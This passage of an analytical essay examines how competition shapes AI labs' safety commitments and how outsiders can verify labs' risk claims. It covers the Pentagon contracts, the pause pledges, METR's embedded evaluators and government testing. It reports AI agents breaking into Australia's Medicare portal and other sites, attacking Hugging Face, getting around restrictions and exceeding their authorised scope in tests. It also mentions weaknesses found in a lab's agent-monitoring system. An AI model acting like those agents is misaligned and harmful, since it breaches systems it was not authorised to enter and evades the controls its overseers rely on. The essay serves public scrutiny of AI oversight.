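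The law therefore makes some of Anthropic's statements more believable, particularly specific ones about revenue, contracts or past incidents. It adds much less credibility to the long list of things that might go wrong. Lawyers put remote dangers in a prospectus because an omission could lead to a lawsuit, while an extra warning has almost no downside. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic would probably have mentioned catastrophe whether its leaders put the chance at 0.1% or 10%.

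Securities law also protects investors, not the public. A lab that failed to disclose a danger to its profits could owe its shareholders billions. If the danger was to the public and never threatened the share price, shareholders would have no claim, and the people endangered could not sue under these laws.

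## How competition changes the labs' safety positions

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Any lab that restrains itself takes this risk. Dario Amodei expects rivals to copy the restraint at least some of the time, while others expect them to take the careful lab's business until it abandons its restraint.

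### The two theories

Amodei calls his theory the "race to the top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

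He concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that its lead makes everyone else move faster. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

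The opposing theory is that a lab that pauses alone falls behind without making anyone safer. Fudan University describes a report that reaches this conclusion and proposes a pause only if frontier labs in several countries pause together and can verify that the others have done so.

If Amodei is right, rivals should adopt a lab's restraint fairly soon, and the lab should gain staff or customers. If the opposing theory is right, a rival should take the business and the first lab should later relax its rule. Neither theory explains much when a lab becomes more careful because of an accident or an official's demand, which may also happen.

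### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. According to The Intercept (2026), he said it prohibited mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The next day OpenAI published what it called the relevant contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on March 2 it added a stricter clause on surveillance.

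OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, and attached limits to it:

| | Anthropic's restrictions | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
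| Technical enforcement | None after delivery | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, and its cleared staff help oversee the work |
| Intelligence agencies | No general exclusion | The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, need a new agreement |

OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. If officials dropped a policy requiring human control, the clause would seem to permit what the policy had forbidden. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published wording specifies a dated version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the sentence citing that directive is about testing the weapons.

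OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. That restriction would rule out a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its connection, but not obviously a connected weapon controlled from a server.

The two companies' positions are closer on surveillance. The March 2 clause covers data bought from private companies. Existing law largely permits such purchases, and Amodei later asked Congress to restrict them. If OpenAI's reading of the clause is right, the Pentagon accepted a limit on some lawful uses from OpenAI just after punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out unintended collection, and Anthropic had also feared that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

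OpenAI's enforcement is much stronger on paper. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and can update them, so it could presumably block a request during an operation. Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might interfere in this way, although Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, but it did care about refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites records obtained in a lawsuit, which show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI's control over its filters and the military's wish for few refusals work together in practice, and The Intercept complained that OpenAI had offered no proof that its limits would hold.

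The episode fits parts of both theories. Anthropic, the more restrained lab, lost the business to OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's main demand, as the opposing theory predicts. But OpenAI did not drop the limits altogether. It claimed to have more guardrails than Anthropic, added a third prohibition on high-stakes automated decisions, and criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies. It evidently thought looking less careful than Anthropic would hurt it. In July it restated all three limits as principles for its national security work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

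Anthropic received some of the support that Amodei's theory predicts. Downloads of Claude rose after the refusal, and employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court. The employees' brief can't have caused OpenAI to strengthen the surveillance clause, because OpenAI did so a week before Anthropic sued on March 9. OpenAI said it had added the clause to make its principles as clear as possible.

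In October Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, asked in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson whether OpenAI's deal was principled or opportunistic. OpenAI answered that the agreement explicitly banned mass domestic surveillance, fully autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reports. That answer leaves the question of motive open and overstates the published weapons clause, which is conditional.

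Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon was not simply opportunistic. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and asked officials to offer every lab the same terms. Yet the deal also gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude when Anthropic needed to be hard to replace. Neither company is a neutral judge. Daniela Amodei's remarks appeared in the week Anthropic filed its prospectus. Her brother Dario had apologised for the tone of his leaked message about the deal, but not for Anthropic's position.

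### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds if adequate safeguards were not ready. A new version, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises safeguards, published evaluations and regular explanations of how it handles risks, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Giga.law's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment* reports that the company would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

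That exception is very broad. Because the leading American labs are so close in ability, a comparable model will usually exist or soon appear. If three equally capable labs all adopted the same rule, each could point to the other two, and none would pause.

The revision took effect on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. A spokeswoman told Time that the two were unrelated, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). That is plausible because the Pentagon was objecting to limits on how it could use Claude and had little reason to care when Anthropic paused training. The company attributed the revision to competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world could become "less safe".

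Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on this argument in a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic thinks that developing very powerful AI quickly has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it, and 60% if anyone else does. Suppose also, to complete the example, that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first. If it stays in the race, the chance of a good outcome is

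(1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 60%) ≈ 67%

and if it drops out, the chance is 60%. Staying in looks better. But if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, and so lowers their chance of success from 60% to 50%, the total falls to 60% and Anthropic gains nothing by competing. This is essentially Mowshowitz's objection. The case for not pausing alone therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the others, and on whether it really is more careful than they are. Every lab is tempted to believe the second.

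Of the four episodes, this one supports the opposing theory most clearly, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for relaxing its rule. The fit is imperfect, though. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to fall behind, but two days later it refused the Pentagon's terms at much greater immediate risk. The company may have judged that it could survive losing a customer but not losing its place at the frontier.

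### The pledge OpenAI matched

The dispute's best example of a race to the top began on September 12, when Anthropic made a specific pledge on embedded evaluators. OpenAI, its closest rival, promised almost at once to match it, and the White House Accord recommended similar steps across the industry later that month.

However, OpenAI had its own reasons to agree. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and Altman said the company had already been discussing pacing for weeks. Both labs could therefore have been responding to the same accident. The pledge was also easy to make, and most of the difficulty comes later, when an evaluator asks to see something valuable. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but writes in thezvi that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because both labs have intellectual property to protect and have not given evaluators the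 full access employees have.

### What the labs delayed

Reports about Anthropic's November announcement disagree on what the company delayed. The Business Times first says it was the release of a new model, and later says it was pretraining. According to Amodei's essay, as StanislavKrym quotes it, Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but postponed this until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to guard the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay.

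Anthropic separately decided to hold back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Freedom Bunker. Neither this decision nor the training delay withdraws a model that customers already use, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current models remain available during the delay.

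Anthropic had also disclosed a training delay before it sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's October 26 prospectus said it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights against theft. This is presumably the same delay, so Amodei did not keep it from investors until after the offering, though they had to find it among the risk factors.

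OpenAI's delays began earlier. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it stopped training its most capable models after further incidents, which the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links to agents probing government websites. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

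| Lab | What it delayed | When in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos-class models | February to June | Risk of misuse for hacking |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks, disclosed by September 1 | Incidents in which models took unauthorised actions |
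| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | From late September | Agents that got around restrictions |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January 2027 | Security of the weights, and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced November 30 | Detection of misuse |

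Both labs had just discovered that their own agents had attacked outsiders, so they had good reasons to pause whatever the other did. These delays may therefore not be a race to the top, with each lab following the other, even though *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could not return until their teams had met set security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

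The six-week delay is a better test because Anthropic says no accident forced it, but it is also harder to verify. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky, but notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule.

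Amodei has claimed that Anthropic gave up more in the earlier delay. Answering a critic of the withdrawn pledge in October, he said Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* reports. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute make some loss plausible. By May, while Anthropic was still restricting access, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April result on a simulated network. But both labs now give some models to selected partners first. That practice may have spread by example, though OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June because the government asked it to.

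### What Google did meanwhile

The opposing theory predicts that a rival will keep going while others hold back. Google's four Gemini 4 releases that autumn fit that prediction, but Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models too. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, Freedom Bunker reports. On November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far, and limited Mythos to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC.

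Google's autumn releases are therefore weak evidence of how much the training delay will hurt Anthropic. A lab sells the models it has finished, so the loss from starting training in January instead of November comes months later, when the new model would have been ready. Customers had no reason to leave in December. Investors did not clearly object to the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay.

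### Which restraints spread

Rivals were quickest to adopt restraints that required little sacrifice at first, such as the evaluator pledge and the written limit on surveillance. OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's flat ban on autonomous weapons, which would have put the contract at risk, and Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause because its rivals might not pause. When labs did give up valuable training time or a planned release, they had usually just had an accident or a bad test result. This suggests that competition is a poor way to spread safety practices that require large sacrifices, though it can spread less demanding ones. Amodei seems to have reached a similar view, since he now wants the law to require the more demanding practices.

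Four episodes in ten months can't establish much more than that. All of them involve Anthropic, three involve OpenAI, and two followed the same attack on Hugging Face, so they are not independent of one another. They are also the episodes that made the news. Few outsiders would hear about it if a lab quietly copied a rival's testing method or shortened its own tests to keep up.

Anthropic's next decision could provide better evidence of how competition affects safety commitments. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments and may extend the training delay beyond January. If Anthropic waited longer while Google or OpenAI pulled ahead, it would be hard to argue that competition always weakens restraint. If it started training on schedule, outsiders would not know whether the model's security was ready or the company had given in to competitive pressure.

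## What lets outsiders check a lab's risk statement

If Anthropic starts training its next model in January, it will presumably say that the weights are now secure. Almost nobody outside the company could confirm this, because the evidence is on Anthropic's own systems. Most lab warnings and reassurances have the same problem. Outsiders can send evaluators into the lab, test its models, read its incident reports, listen to its staff, or pass laws that require it to disclose more. In each case it matters what the checker can see, who pays, and whether the lab can end the arrangement.

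### What METR found at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data.

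Outsiders could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version hedged this claim. It gave a best guess slightly under 2, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

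The public sentence left out the doubt that a reader most needed to know about, though it wasn't false. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which nobody could have learned from the public report alone.

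Readers now have to trust much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without being able to check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. The report does at least list which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give rivals "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is plausible, but outsiders need the same information to judge whether the speedup will continue. The published estimate is also imprecise, since METR's central figure is a 2x speedup but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

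METR's assessment is still more credible than Anthropic's. METR is funded by donations, including about $71 million in commitments announced in August, and takes no payment from labs, though they give it free use of their models. Its staff also had not expected much acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. But METR can do this work only if a lab invites it.

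### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

McCandlish said this study was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators Dario Amodei promised in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the first team, also from METR, had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

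SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, so a favourable report from it should be less persuasive than the same report from METR.

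UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The two roles share daily access but little else. A bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot dismiss them, and their agency can order it to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of inspectors, and that six people reading everything a frontier lab produces will miss things (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

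METR's arrangement is better than bank supervision in one respect, because bank examiners mostly keep their findings secret. Supervisors' legal powers also don't guarantee prompt action. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In September Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations. Their terms, as set out by the assessors and in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are much narrower than Anthropic's terms for METR:

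| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls; six people for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Results on released models only |
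| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there is no standard for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

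If an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the employee had said.

The limit on Transluce is more serious. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. The public will therefore learn least about the kind of model that caused the most embarrassing incident in Australia, described below. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

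OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI broke a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz notes, however, that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Outsiders can still find problems if a lab gives them access without employing them. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in October. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March.

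### What government testers can see

The US testing centre, CAISI, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a model's abilities themselves rather than rely on the lab's description. But they cannot learn from the model alone how fast the lab's research is going or what its AI agents did inside the company last month. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often get little time, information or access to the model. The European Union's code of practice calls for labs to provide "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

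Labs and testers also worry about what the other side will learn. A company that saw the test questions could train its model on them, and a government can't hand over classified questions. Google DeepMind has taken part in a pilot of a partial solution, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

A bigger weakness is that a lab can decline outside testing. In September Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and the decision caused concern in the British government (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI's tests in April had been the best independent support for Anthropic's warning about an earlier Mythos model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's judgement about chemical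 and biological risks relied largely on subjective evidence. It also found that the company had disclosed no independent assessment of the private information behind that judgement, so the public had little besides Anthropic's opinion to rely on for those risks.

CAISI has more leverage because labs know the Commerce Department can restrict a model. But it has stopped publishing reports, so outsiders now learn little from its tests.

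### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

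- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had found the breach in a review of old agent runs and recorded it.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon.
- On September 15, the agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline.
- On September 19, the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

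OpenAI therefore took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. It said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The company deserves some credit for reporting it.

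But the delay changes how OpenAI's other statements look. When it announced on August 18 that it had paused some training because of the Hugging Face attack, its audience didn't know that it already had a record of a break-in at a foreign government's website. On September 9, its chief global affairs officer asked Congress for mandatory rules that would include incident reporting. OpenAI reported the break-in that same day, four weeks after learning of it, in an email that reached Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, when it was still the morning of September 9 in California.

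Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public. This may well be true. But on September 1 OpenAI could have said nothing about Medicare while it was still deciding what to say. Listeners therefore have to ask whether "no further incidents" means that there were none, that OpenAI has missed some, or that it will report them later.

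Anthropic's reassurance has a similar limit. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government sites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he told the inquiry, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during tests only after OpenAI's disclosure of an attack led it to review more than 141,000 runs, BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests* reports.

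OpenAI says it now tells victims of a breach immediately, even if it has only partial information. It took no more than 48 hours to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach. If a lab consistently follows this rule, a month without reports is evidence that little has happened.

The Australian government was also reluctant to publicize the breach. The security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it "without mutual agreement". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches in late September, and the detailed timeline came out only on November 23, after a senator requested the documents.

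### Staff as witnesses

Lab employees see evidence that their companies don't publish. In July, 1,134 of them asked the government to build the means to pace AI development. Their letter showed that worry was common among people who work on these systems at competing companies, which is hard to explain as one lab's marketing. But readers can't tell from a signature what persuaded the person who signed, and colleagues who share an office and read the same essays don't form their opinions independently. The letter was also a policy request, which readers can't check the way they can check a test result.

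Jacob Coxon went further when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, writing that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's reply may be the more valuable evidence, since he still worked at Anthropic and his admission reflected badly on the company.

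Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would vest, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He is therefore a good witness to what researchers believe, but he did not claim to have seen misconduct. Emil Michael of the Pentagon dismissed the warning by arguing about the remedy and did not address Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs.

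The claim that a public relations firm helped Coxon comes from one outlet, Pirate Wires, which cited two unnamed people and an email in which the firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book him for an interview on September 9. When a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered "Not at all". Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. A false denial would be a reason to trust him less, but nobody has independently confirmed the report.

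Labs can also discourage employees from talking to outside evaluators. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, reports that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Balesni also says that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would matter even if OpenAI is right, because embedded assessors depend on conversations with them.

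### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A lab could therefore break the law by exaggerating or hiding a danger. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

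New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In late October, Anthropic was taking in about $1 million every seven minutes, so the fines matter less than the embarrassment of a public case.

SB 53 would probably not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. Reports under it are also confidential, so they help officials more than the public.

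Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit. From January 1, 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, MINT Research reports. An auditor would then have to examine whether a lab does what it promised, which none of OpenAI's pilots covers. The labs will choose and pay their auditors, as companies do when their accounts are audited.

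Lawsuits can also produce evidence. In November California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but if the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents that a voluntary assessor could not.

### Public trust and kept promises

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, before the dispute began, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. This distrust helps explain why both labs and officials now want outside evaluators to vouch for them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites an August 2026 survey, taken before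 the public there learned of the Medicare breach, in which 44% of people in Australia saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

Outsiders can judge how far to trust a lab by checking which promises it has kept. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned eight commitments made to the Biden White House into a detailed scoring guide and used it to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

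The method counts a promise as kept only if the company has shown that it kept it. A lab with excellent security that it never describes would score zero, so the 17% may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. A company could also score well by describing a practice it doesn't follow. The study assessed promises from 2023, and OpenAI's high score did not predict how it would handle the Medicare breach a year later.

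Promises to officials who can sue are easier to enforce. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group considers the most important to be a requirement that the new company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not its profits, when making safety and security decisions. Anyone checking whether the directors comply would need to know what they discussed.
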